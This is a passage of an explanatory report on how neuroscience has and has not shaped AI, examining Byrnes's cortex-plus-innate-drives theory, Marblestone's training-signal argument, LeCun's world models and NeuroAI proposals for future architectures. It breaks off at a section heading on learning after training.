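# The track record of neuroscience-inspired AI and what it says about future AI architectures

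## What brain-inspired AI means

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose design draws on the study of brains. In 1943, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified nerve cells that could carry out logical operations. Every leading AI system today is built on distant descendants of those networks. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) traced both deep learning and reinforcement learning back to research on brains and animal behaviour. They added that the brain is the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. The question for this report is whether that history is a reason to expect engineers to build future AI like a brain.

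Researchers disagree about how much AI owes to neuroscience. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the standard examples and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Some of the disagreement is about history, but much of it comes from different uses of the word "inspired". For example, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) says that attention, the central operation of the transformer, emulates "covert attention" in the brain. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in an essay for Asterisk, wrote that the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, "owes little to the brain". These claims can't both be right if "inspired" means the same thing in each, so its different senses need separate terms.

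### Neurons, weights and training

A biological neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when those signals are strong enough, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Signals pass between neurons at synapses, and experience changes their strength. An artificial neuron retains little of this. It multiplies each incoming number by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function *f*.

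output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

One common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.6 and a bias of 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1, so the neuron outputs 0.5. A network is many such neurons, usually in layers, with the outputs of one layer used as inputs to the next. In McCulloch and Pitts's simpler version, according to the online course neuro4ml, neurons were either on or off and every weight was plus or minus 1.

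In a modern network the weights start out random and the output is useless. Training means changing the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, describe the crudest way to do this, the "twiddle" algorithm. Nudge one weight, see whether the loss fell, keep the change or reverse it, and move on to the next weight. A network with a billion weights would need about a billion trials to adjust each weight once. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart and colleagues brought to wide attention in 1986, starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and each weight then takes a small step downhill:

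new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Rumelhart and colleagues recognised that backpropagation was not a plausible account of how the brain learns. The error signal would have to travel backwards along connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, and nobody has observed such wiring in the brain.

### Reward and the brain regions that matter here

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers that score how well things just went. Value is the total future reward that the learner expects from its present situation, and a reward prediction error is the difference between the reward it expected and what it got. A rat that expects one food pellet and finds three has a positive error; if it finds none, the error is negative. Temporal-difference learning, a family of methods central to much reinforcement learning, updates each estimate of value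 using the next prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome.

Arguments about AI and the brain often involve the same few regions. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, supports perception, planning and language. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, sometimes after a single exposure, and replays them later. The striatum, deep in the brain, helps select actions. It receives signals from neurons that release dopamine, many of which track reward prediction errors.

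The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, governs drives such as hunger and a fair amount of social behaviour. Marblestone's essay cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and push the animal to seek company. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, handles many reflexes and contains the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, puts the cortex, hippocampus and striatum in a "learning subsystem" and the hypothalamus and brainstem in a "steering subsystem" that determines what the learning subsystem is meant to learn.

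### Three parts of an architecture

Engineers often use the word "architecture" for a network's wiring alone. A forecast about the design of future AI needs a broader sense, with three parts:

- Network structure: which units connect to which, and what special-purpose modules (a memory store, say) the system has.
- The learning rule: how the weights change.
- The training signals: the quantities that learning raises or lowers, such as a reward or an error.

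Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay uses nearly the same division. He thinks AI has substantially mastered structure and learning rules, but the question of which training signals to use "remains deeply underexplored".

A system can resemble the brain in only one of these three parts. Convolutional networks, which process images, take their layered structure from the visual cortex, but engineers usually train them by backpropagation on images that people have labelled. In work from 2016 onwards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues made the learning rule a little more brain-like by sending the error back through random connections instead of ones that mirror the forward connections. The network still learned, because its forward weights gradually aligned with the random feedback, though the method did not scale to very deep networks. An engineer could adopt this rule without changing the network's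 structure or training data.

A designer can also change the training signals without changing the network's architecture. Marblestone and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a face-recognising area of the brain might first learn from a crude innate rule, such as "two dots above a line", and later from signals tied to social reward. A designer could train a transformer on brain-like signals of this kind even though its architecture is nothing like the cortex's.

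It is also hard to establish how closely a system resembles the brain. Etter (2025) acknowledges in *The brain as a blueprint* that the precise rule by which synapses change remains unknown, so nobody can yet say with confidence that an artificial learning rule matches the brain's. Similarity between a network's internal activity and the cortex's is also weak evidence about how the cortex is wired or what it minimises. *Beyond the reducing valve* points to a large comparison in which networks with quite different structures and training objectives predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well.

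### Four relations between neuroscience and AI

Engineers sometimes copy an idea from brain data. The clearest case is the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer, modelled on the "simple" and "complex" cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found by recording from single neurons in the visual cortex.

In other cases the brain only suggests an idea. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units on each example, which keeps the network from fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Hassabis and colleagues link it to the randomness of neural firing, as does the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*. It is fair to call this inspiration, but the technique does not follow from the fact that neurons are noisy.

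Influence also runs from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had worked out temporal-difference learning by the late 1980s, and in the 1990s neuroscientists used it to explain the firing of dopamine neurons. The recordings of those neurons strongly supported the theory, but they could not have inspired it because they came later.

Convergence occurs when engineering and evolution independently produce similar designs. Gershman's example is randomness in computation. Engineers have long used Monte Carlo methods, which approximate a probability distribution by drawing random samples from it. Some researchers hypothesize that the variability of neural activity serves the same purpose, which would make this a case of convergence.

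Gershman uses "convergence" more broadly, for any case in which engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain. He treats such a match as a useful clue that the algorithm is on the right track, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. Hassabis and colleagues give it more weight, calling it validation and arguing that finding a known algorithm in the brain is strong support for its place in a general intelligence. The narrower sense matters most for forecasting because, unlike copying, convergence in that sense could give future AI a brain-like design even if engineers read no neuroscience.

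### Tests for credit

When somebody credits neuroscience with an advance in AI, four questions help check the claim. Did the neuroscience finding come before the AI method? Was it specific enough to guide the design? Did the borrowed feature cause the advance, and is that feature still in use?

Whether neuroscience came before an AI method can depend on what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology, so they credit neuroscience with the animal-conditioning experiments that preceded temporal-difference learning. Under a narrower definition that includes only data about neurons, neuroscience loses most of that credit.

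Many claims of brain inspiration are not specific enough. Gershman grants that inspiration will always be loose, since nobody could transfer every biological detail, but he worries that this makes the notion empty. Choosing which details to transfer already requires a theory of what the computation is for. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories is far more hopeful about brain-inspired algorithms, but in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) he makes a harsher version of the same complaint. He says that for too long people could take their "toy ideas of how cognition works" and find some justification for them in the brain's complexity. Since an enthusiast and a sceptic agree on this, it seems right to give vague resemblance to the brain very little weight.

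A method may borrow from the brain but succeed because of something its designers added, so it is important to ask which feature made it succeed. Convolutional networks, for example, save many parameters by applying the same filter across the whole image, but Gershman points out that the assumption behind this contradicts Hubel and Wiesel's own recordings.

An idea can remain in use after the machine that introduced it is abandoned. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was a room-sized learning machine with 512 adjustable connections. Its design did not last, but Zador argues that later work kept its core idea that a network learns by adjusting its connections. That idea owed much to the neuroscientist Donald Hebb.

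Attention in transformers passes some of the tests but not all. Research on visual attention came first, and the operation is still in use. But the attention that Hassabis and colleagues describe in primates moves from one location to the next, while a transformer compares all the positions available to it in parallel and takes a weighted mixture of their contents. Researchers did not get that calculation from recordings of neurons. It seems fair to call transformer attention "loosely suggested by the brain", which gives neuroscience some credit for the general idea but little for the mechanism.

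### How developers build today's strongest systems

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further to behave in particular ways. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company trained them on material from the public internet, on datasets that were partly public and partly private, and on synthetic data, which other models had produced. Further training then shapes the model towards the values in a written constitution. OpenAI's process is broadly similar, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training stops before release, so Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and depends on its input and tools for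 anything later. One model can also direct many others. Anthropic says its newer flagship, *Claude Fable 5.2*, can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Outsiders know less about the networks themselves. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed, so these models could be more or less brain-like than outsiders expect.

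### Three forecasts

The forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Byrnes expects it to combine a cortex-like learner with built-in drives that train the learner. Many researchers in NeuroAI, the field that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to study the brain, expect neuroscience to supply principles that AI still lacks. Others follow Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with enough computing power and data beat hand-crafted detail. They expect engineering and scale to determine the design, whether or not it resembles a brain.

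## The case for a cortex-like learner with innate drives

Steven Byrnes expects that language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that researchers will instead reach it with a learning algorithm much closer to the brain's. He sets out the neuroscience in a series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. His forecasts appear mainly in his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

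He expects AGI to be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention, because humanity manages such projects without outside help. He gives little weight to very good exam results as a sign of AGI. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he writes that he neither knows nor cares exactly where the line between AGI and lesser systems falls.

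### From the cortex to a compact algorithm

Proponents argue that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that the genome is too small to have filled the cortex with adult knowledge. Yet the same algorithm enabled humans to invent both farming and science. They conclude that a compact and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that someone will eventually find it or something similar.

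Byrnes starts with the idea of "learning from scratch", which he defines in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026). A part of the brain learns from scratch if its early output helps the animal no more often than chance would, and it becomes useful only by learning during the animal's life. He thinks this is true of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The genome still supplies the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, so he doesn't mean that these regions are blank slates. An untrained neural network also has all of these, but its output is useless until it is trained.

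The adult cortex handles vision, speech, movement and planning, yet its tissue looks broadly similar throughout. Byrnes thinks this is because it runs roughly one algorithm with different inputs and training signals, much as engineers can train transformers to produce text, images, music or robot movements. He also points out that the older three-layer cortex shades gradually into the six-layer kind, as one would expect if evolution had varied the settings of a single algorithm. Two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles, have no series of working intermediates between them.

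The genome argument rests partly on arithmetic. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so the plan for the entire body fits in about 750 megabytes. The cerebellum alone has some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. If the genome specified just one of sixteen nearby inputs for each of these cells, the list of choices would take 25 gigabytes. Byrnes concludes that the fine wiring is probably random, in which case the neurons downstream have to learn which mixtures are useful. He notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure.

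The genome's small size is a good argument against a stored list of connections, but a short program can generate an elaborate pattern. A small genome could therefore encode rules that build a fair amount of useful structure into the cortex. It seems safe to say that nobody is born with a concept of debt or soy sauce, but an inborn sense of objects or number is much harder to rule out on grounds of genome size.

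Newborns offer another test, because Byrnes's view implies that anything useful they do without learning comes from outside the cortex. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. This evidence fits Byrnes's hypothesis but doesn't settle it, because newborns are hard to study. For example, researchers have argued for decades over whether babies who stick out their tongues at adults are imitating them, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies do it. Older babies may have learned what they do, since even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds.

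The premise about farming and science concerns how widely the algorithm applies. Eight billion people share nearly the same brain design, which changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People have used it to work out quantum mechanics and build rockets, neither of which has much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes finds it hard to see how a collection of special-purpose tricks could have done this. He finds it easier to imagine an algorithm that relies on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and things are made of other things. Size also seems to matter. In Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 22% in frogs.

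One objection is that no individual brain invented science, which depended heavily on culture built up over thousands of years. Byrnes answers that groups of brain-like AIs could build a culture too. He adds that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language, while a language model trained on no language would never produce any.

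If all this is right, the brain proves that such an algorithm is possible. Byrnes thinks finding it is easier than the brain's complexity suggests, because researchers would need only the learning algorithm, not the contents of a trained adult brain. Similarly, a few lines of code can produce an artificial network with millions of features that nobody designed. Researchers could take the algorithm from neuroscience or converge on it by reinventing it.

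However, the existence of an algorithm doesn't show that engineers will need it. To argue that they will, Byrnes relies on a further claim, that language models cannot scale to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He states this claim in *Foom & Doom 1* but openly declines to argue for it there. His reasons elsewhere have a lot to do with continual learning, which is lasting learning during use. Even if the neuroscience is entirely correct, the forecast could still be wrong if language models turn out to be good enough.

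### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that a far better kind of AI could still be undiscovered, even though it would be worth a fortune. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but gives examples of good ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the mathematics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Suitcases are not a great comparison, since few people were trying to improve them. His better argument is that the cortex plainly works, and there is clearly something important about learning that nobody yet understands. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do, and none yields more than a toy simulation.

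Byrnes doubts that language models will find the missing algorithm before people do, because he expects them to remain ordinary research aids like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He allows for the possibility, but says it would not change his main concern, which is what happens after the discovery.

### How innate circuits train a learner

A learning algorithm needs something to determine what it learns. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does this. He compares its contents to business logic, the programmers' term for the long list of specific rules in software such as a tax program. One rule produces goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to a shortage of food by causing hunger, rewarding the cortex for finding food and delaying growth. Humans and squirrels have similar learning subsystems but different rules, so humans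 learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Similarly, one game-playing program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

The theory also explains why mammals process visual input twice, once in the brainstem and once in the cortex. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes them run. The genome could not connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. Innate reactions like this one therefore need detectors that are also innate.

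Byrnes rejects the discredited "triune brain" model, in which a rational new brain sits on top of an emotional, reptilian one, though his two subsystems will remind some readers of it. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. He attributes compassion and a sense of justice, as well as hunger, to drives from the steering subsystem.

This leaves a puzzle. People feel ashamed of a bad exam grade, but no innate circuit contains the concept of a grade. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, which he places mostly in and around the striatum. They work in four steps:

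1. The cortex produces a "thought", Byrnes's word for its whole pattern of activity at one moment, whether a perception, a memory or a plan.
2. Hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors receive that pattern. Each one predicts a single steering signal, such as a racing heart, tears or goosebumps.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information from its own senses and reacts.
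4. When the steering subsystem has direct evidence of what the reaction should have been, that becomes the correct answer, and each assessor adjusts its connections to predict better next time.

In the simplest version, an assessor adds up its weighted inputs, as an artificial neuron does, and changes each weight by this rule:

change in weight = learning rate × (actual signal − predicted signal) × input

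An assessor only predicts an innate reaction, in a form that a hardwired circuit can use. It doesn't convey what a grade is to the steering subsystem.

### A worked example: laughter

In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem follows a fixed rule that triggers laughter when there is some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and others are present. He thinks laughter evolved as a signal that a fight or chase is only play, like a dog's play bow or the ultrasonic chirps that rats make when researchers tickle them.

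A baby doesn't need concepts to laugh when tickled. A sudden touch on the neck triggers an innate startle, which counts as evidence of danger, while other innate signals indicate that she is safe with her parent. She laughs because the signals of danger and safety occur together.

Suppose that some years later a teacher shouts at her and her heart races while neurons in her cortex that represent "the teacher is angry with me" are active. The assessor that predicts a racing heart starts with a weight of 0 on those neurons, so it predicts 0 when the correct value is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an input of 1, the weight rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875 after two more incidents. From then on, just thinking about an angry teacher produces a strong prediction. When the steering subsystem has no direct evidence either way, it follows the prediction, and her heart speeds up a little. Meanwhile,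 another assessor has learned that being among friends predicts calm.

A friend tells her that he called the teacher "Mum" in front of the whole class. The thought activates the danger assessor, but the safety assessor responds more strongly because she is sitting with a friend and it happened to somebody else. She laughs. The innate circuit has not changed since she was a baby and still contains nothing about teachers, but its inputs now depend on concepts she has learned. Marblestone's Asterisk essay explains embarrassment in much the same way. In its example, a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires feels shame, although his steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist.

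The example shows how the mechanism could work, but there is less evidence that it does. Marblestone writes that researchers have found the relevant circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes is more cautious about his own theory. He cannot say which neurons are involved and suspects that nobody has studied them. He also admits that he can explain away cases that don't fit by appealing to signals he left out, which a reader could fairly call special pleading. Haseltine's *The Purpose of Laughter* describes a scientific review arguing that the brain produces spontaneous laughter and polite conversational laughter by different routes. Byrnes allows for some voluntary control, but a single innate circuit probably doesn't explain all laughter.

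### Why Byrnes calls this actor-critic model-based RL

In reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" estimates how well things will turn out. The method is model-based if the system also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Byrnes finds all of these parts in the brain. In his account, the cortex is both the actor and the model, because it proposes plans and predicts what will follow from them. One of the Thought Assessors is the critic, predicting how good or bad a thought will prove. The steering subsystem supplies the reward.

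Suppose someone is cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. The reward comes only when the sweater is on, but she keeps climbing because the critic estimates that the plan is good. If a better idea occurs to her halfway up, such as turning on the heating, the critic gives it a higher value and it replaces the first plan. Byrnes thinks the brain makes many decisions this way, by comparing one thought with the next.

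He uses the label "actor-critic model-based RL" loosely and doubts that the brain would meet a strict definition of it. In textbooks, rewards usually depend on the state of the world and the action taken, while in his account they also depend on what the animal is thinking. He says the brain's particular version of this kind of RL has yet to be invented.

A system of this kind does nothing useful without a reward function. Byrnes's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which would have made random moves forever if its programmers had set every reward to zero. He expects a brain-like AGI to need an innate curiosity drive, at least early in training, and perhaps a built-in tendency to pay attention to human speech and activity. With curiosity alone, it might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. It could be intelligent without human social instincts,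 and his alignment research starts from that possibility.

### Biological evidence

The distribution of cell types in the mouse brain provides some support for the division into two subsystems. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, which grouped cells into types according to the genes they were using. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compared the number of types in each region with its number of neurons. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat the same types in huge numbers, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but much more varied ones. This was a surprise, since one neuroscientist had earlier estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. Chen and Macosko suggest that evolution expands a learner by copying its modules, and adds innate behaviours by adding new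 cell types.

These counts fit Byrnes's theory, but they are weak evidence on whether innate circuits train the cortex. Swallowing requires precise control of dozens of muscles in time with breathing, so the brainstem would need specialised cells even if it trained nothing. The thalamus is also among the most diverse regions, although Byrnes regards it as largely part of the cortex's learning machinery. The study isn't independent support for the theory, because Chen and Macosko took the two-subsystem idea from Byrnes and thank him for help with the paper.

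Stimulation experiments are better evidence about drives, because they test cause and effect. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or the experience of isolation. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair and shame in a few human patients. These results support the claim that even social emotions depend on old, deep structures, but they don't show how those structures come to respond to learned concepts.

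Research on songbirds comes closer to answering that question. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times until its own version matches. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in zebra finches while playing a distorting sound over one part of the song. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when an expected distortion did not come. According to Marblestone's Asterisk essay, these error signals shrink when the bird sings to a potential mate. The brain thus computes this reward signal from a learned memory and changes it according to social context. Byrnes's theory predicts this sort of signal, but the recordings do not identify a Thought Assessor, and other theories could explain the same signal.

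Fruit flies provide evidence that a brain can use many training signals at once. Researchers have mapped the fly's whole brain and found about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning by association. This fits Byrnes's proposal much better than it fits the idea of a single all-purpose reward. However, humans and flies last shared an ancestor roughly 700 million years ago, and 20 signals are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands he proposes for people.

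### How simple is the cortex?

Many psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Other researchers talk of "evolutionary pretraining", in which the cortex starts life more like an already trained network. Byrnes finds it hard to tell what most neuroscientists think, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

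The cortex varies by region in the number and thickness of its layers and the shape of its neurons, and one well-known map from 2016 divides it into 180 areas. Byrnes treats these as differences in settings, wiring and training signals within one algorithm. He also thinks that much of the detail is unnecessary for intelligence, since some infants recover fully from brain damage and some adults without a cerebellum hold jobs. He says engineers could look up the details that do matter in the neuroscience literature.

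The details might be harder to use than that suggests, because neuroscientists have described the 180 areas but not the computation in any of them, and an engineer can't copy a setting without knowing what it controls. Learning from scratch also doesn't imply simplicity. By Byrnes's definition, a cortex with 50,000 completely different learning algorithms would still learn from scratch. The forecast of a compact algorithm therefore depends on the cortex being at least roughly uniform, or on most of its variety being unnecessary, and the evidence for either is weaker than the evidence for learning from scratch.

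The history of neural networks is another reason for caution about simple models of the brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's original account of neural networks "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems, yet engineers built useful machines on it. A simplified theory of the cortex could likewise be wrong about the brain and still lead to useful AI, which might then be less brain-like than Byrnes expects.

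### Byrnes's forecasts

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes puts numbers on his expectations. He presents them as guesses:

- Computing power: about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train human-level AGI from scratch, and to run it at human speed.
- Research effort: 0 to 30 person-years would separate the first clearly impressive results from superintelligence.
- Timing: the new kind of AI would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, counting from 2025.

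The computing estimate rests on his opinions about what the brain computes. He puts the requirement at a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at full speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would need a little over three weeks, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

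His estimate of research effort is more unusual. The scenario *AI 2027* allows for millions of person-years over the same stretch of progress. Byrnes expects far less, because language models get a head start from imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to start from nothing. Most of the difficult work would be over by the time it did anything impressive. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and little more to make superhuman.

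A comment on the essay disputes this. The commenter expects the first versions of any new algorithm to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times more computing than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Developers would run them on huge clusters anyway, and would combine them with language models to get results sooner. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play. The commenter also notes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years to develop.

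Byrnes replies to this kind of argument that gradual progress needs a specific bottleneck, and he can't see one. Inefficiency in the early versions seems a good candidate. Researchers probably won't find the most efficient form of the algorithm first, and they will probably run less efficient versions in their data centres until they do. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years therefore looks like the weakest of the three he gives. But it concerns how quickly brain-like AI would improve, so it could be badly wrong even if he is right about the architecture.

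He puts the least weight on his dates. In 2026 he repeated his range of 5 to 25 years, but added that it might be more or less than that.

### Marblestone and LeCun

Adam Marblestone argues more narrowly in his Asterisk essay that what AI researchers can still learn from the brain is which training signals to use. He calls this the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, in reply to Sutton's "bitter lesson". He sees Byrnes's theory as a detailed account of how the brain's own signals might work.

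In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a small working example of the general idea, a computer model of infant vision that learned fairly abstract concepts from two crude signals. The first signal came from an innate detector for one object setting another in motion, and the model labelled the likely cause of the motion a "hand". The second came from a face detector. With both, the model could work out where people were looking, on the assumption that they tend to look at their hands.

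Marblestone's claim doesn't require a new learning algorithm, so it could be useful even if transformers remain the basis of AI. But it is slow to test. He thinks working out the steering subsystem's signals would take brain-mapping megaprojects and new research groups, and that these would need more than a few years to produce results.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, reached a similar design mainly from the engineering side. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes. The designers fix one part of this module, which plays the role of pain or hunger, and the other part, a trainable critic, predicts future values of those fixed costs. An actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost. The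 fixed costs resemble Byrnes's steering subsystem, and the critic resembles a Thought Assessor. Unlike Byrnes, LeCun wants the system to learn mostly by predicting what it observes, with as little reinforcement learning as possible.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops world models. The world model is the most advanced part of his programme. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects it had not seen in training. But its researchers gave it each goal as a picture, so it had no built-in drives. As of late 2026, nobody has shown that LeCun's complete design can compete with the strongest language models.

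## The case for taking missing principles from neuroscience

Many NeuroAI researchers claim less than Byrnes does. They think AI lacks certain abilities that animals have and that neuroscience can show how to supply them, but they don't expect engineers to copy the brain's overall design. An engineer could accept their claim and keep the transformer, perhaps adding a second memory system or a different learning rule. The claim could be true even if the cortex has no single algorithm.

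The best-known statement of this position is *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), a white paper that called for large-scale investment in NeuroAI. Its 27 authors include LeCun, Marblestone and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, so the position has support within AI.

### The embodied Turing test

The white paper begins by crediting neuroscience with inspiring convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and even the basic design of the digital computer, since John von Neumann drew on the little he knew about the brain in the 1940s. Some of this credit is generous. The paper is more convincing when it argues that AI researchers who do borrow from neuroscience often use findings that are decades old, although neuroscientists have learned a great deal since.

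"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" argues that AI researchers should concentrate on perception and movement, the skills that all animals share. It draws on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that abstract thought is a recent trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If so, most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals' abilities, and the remaining step to human-level intelligence is considerably smaller. This would also suit neuroscientists, whose best data come from mice, rats and monkeys.

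Zador and colleagues propose measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if it behaves indistinguishably from the real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

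Researchers would start with worms and flies, then move on to fish and rodents, and finally to primates. They would use recordings of real animals to define each test, and measurements of the animals' muscles and skeletons to build the simulated bodies. They would also draw on neuroscience to design the controllers. One example is "amortized control", in which a slow planning process first works out a movement and a fast reflexive system later takes it over.

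AI has since developed in almost the opposite order. Language models now solve open problems in mathematics, and developing them did not require building an artificial squirrel first. These models may well have picked up the results of human bodily experience from text, as a defender of Moravec could argue, but then engineers have a shortcut that the white paper did not allow for. The test also measures only behaviour. A team might pass the mouse version by training a large network to imitate videos of mice, without using any findings about the mouse brain. The test would be a useful benchmark for robotics, but passing it would be little evidence of whether AI needs neuroscience.

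### Acting in the physical world

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers to discuss what AI could learn from brains. The workshop led to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which appeared in April 2026 and was revised in October. It argues that scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps: AI copes badly with the physical world, most systems stop learning when training ends, and AI uses too much energy and data.

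The first recommendation for the physical gap is to design the body and its controller together, as evolution did. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and springy tendons store and release energy during walking, which leaves the nervous system less to control. Most robots are rigid instead, because rigid bodies are easier to model mathematically. Separate teams also often design a robot's body and its software.

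The authors also recommend that AI learn by predicting the results of its own actions. A child has picked things up for months before she hears the word "heavy", while a language model learns the word from text. They suggest training robots in the order infants seem to follow: watching first, then predicting what their own movements will do, then experimenting to find out what causes what. Predictive coding, a related theory in which each level of the cortex passes upwards only what it failed to predict, is less well established. The authors acknowledge that the direct evidence for it is contested.

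In late 2026, this gap is still wide for household work but much narrower for some specific skills. According to the October text, no system can crack an egg, separate the yolk from the white and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, but walking robots cope with natural terrain and drones race at champion level. Rogers, in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*, describes the company's effort to put its Gemini model inside humanoid robots, which will test whether a model's abilities carry over to the real world. *NeuroAI and Beyond* doesn't trace the drones or the walking robots to any recent discovery about the brain, so their progress is weak evidence for its thesis.

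The longer January version of *NeuroAI and Beyond* goes further and hypothesises that a system needs a body to be generally intelligent, mainly because every agreed example of general intelligence has one. But every agreed example also sleeps and is made of cells, so this doesn't show which shared features matter. An AI without a body might still be transformative if it could do most office work and research.

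### Learning after training

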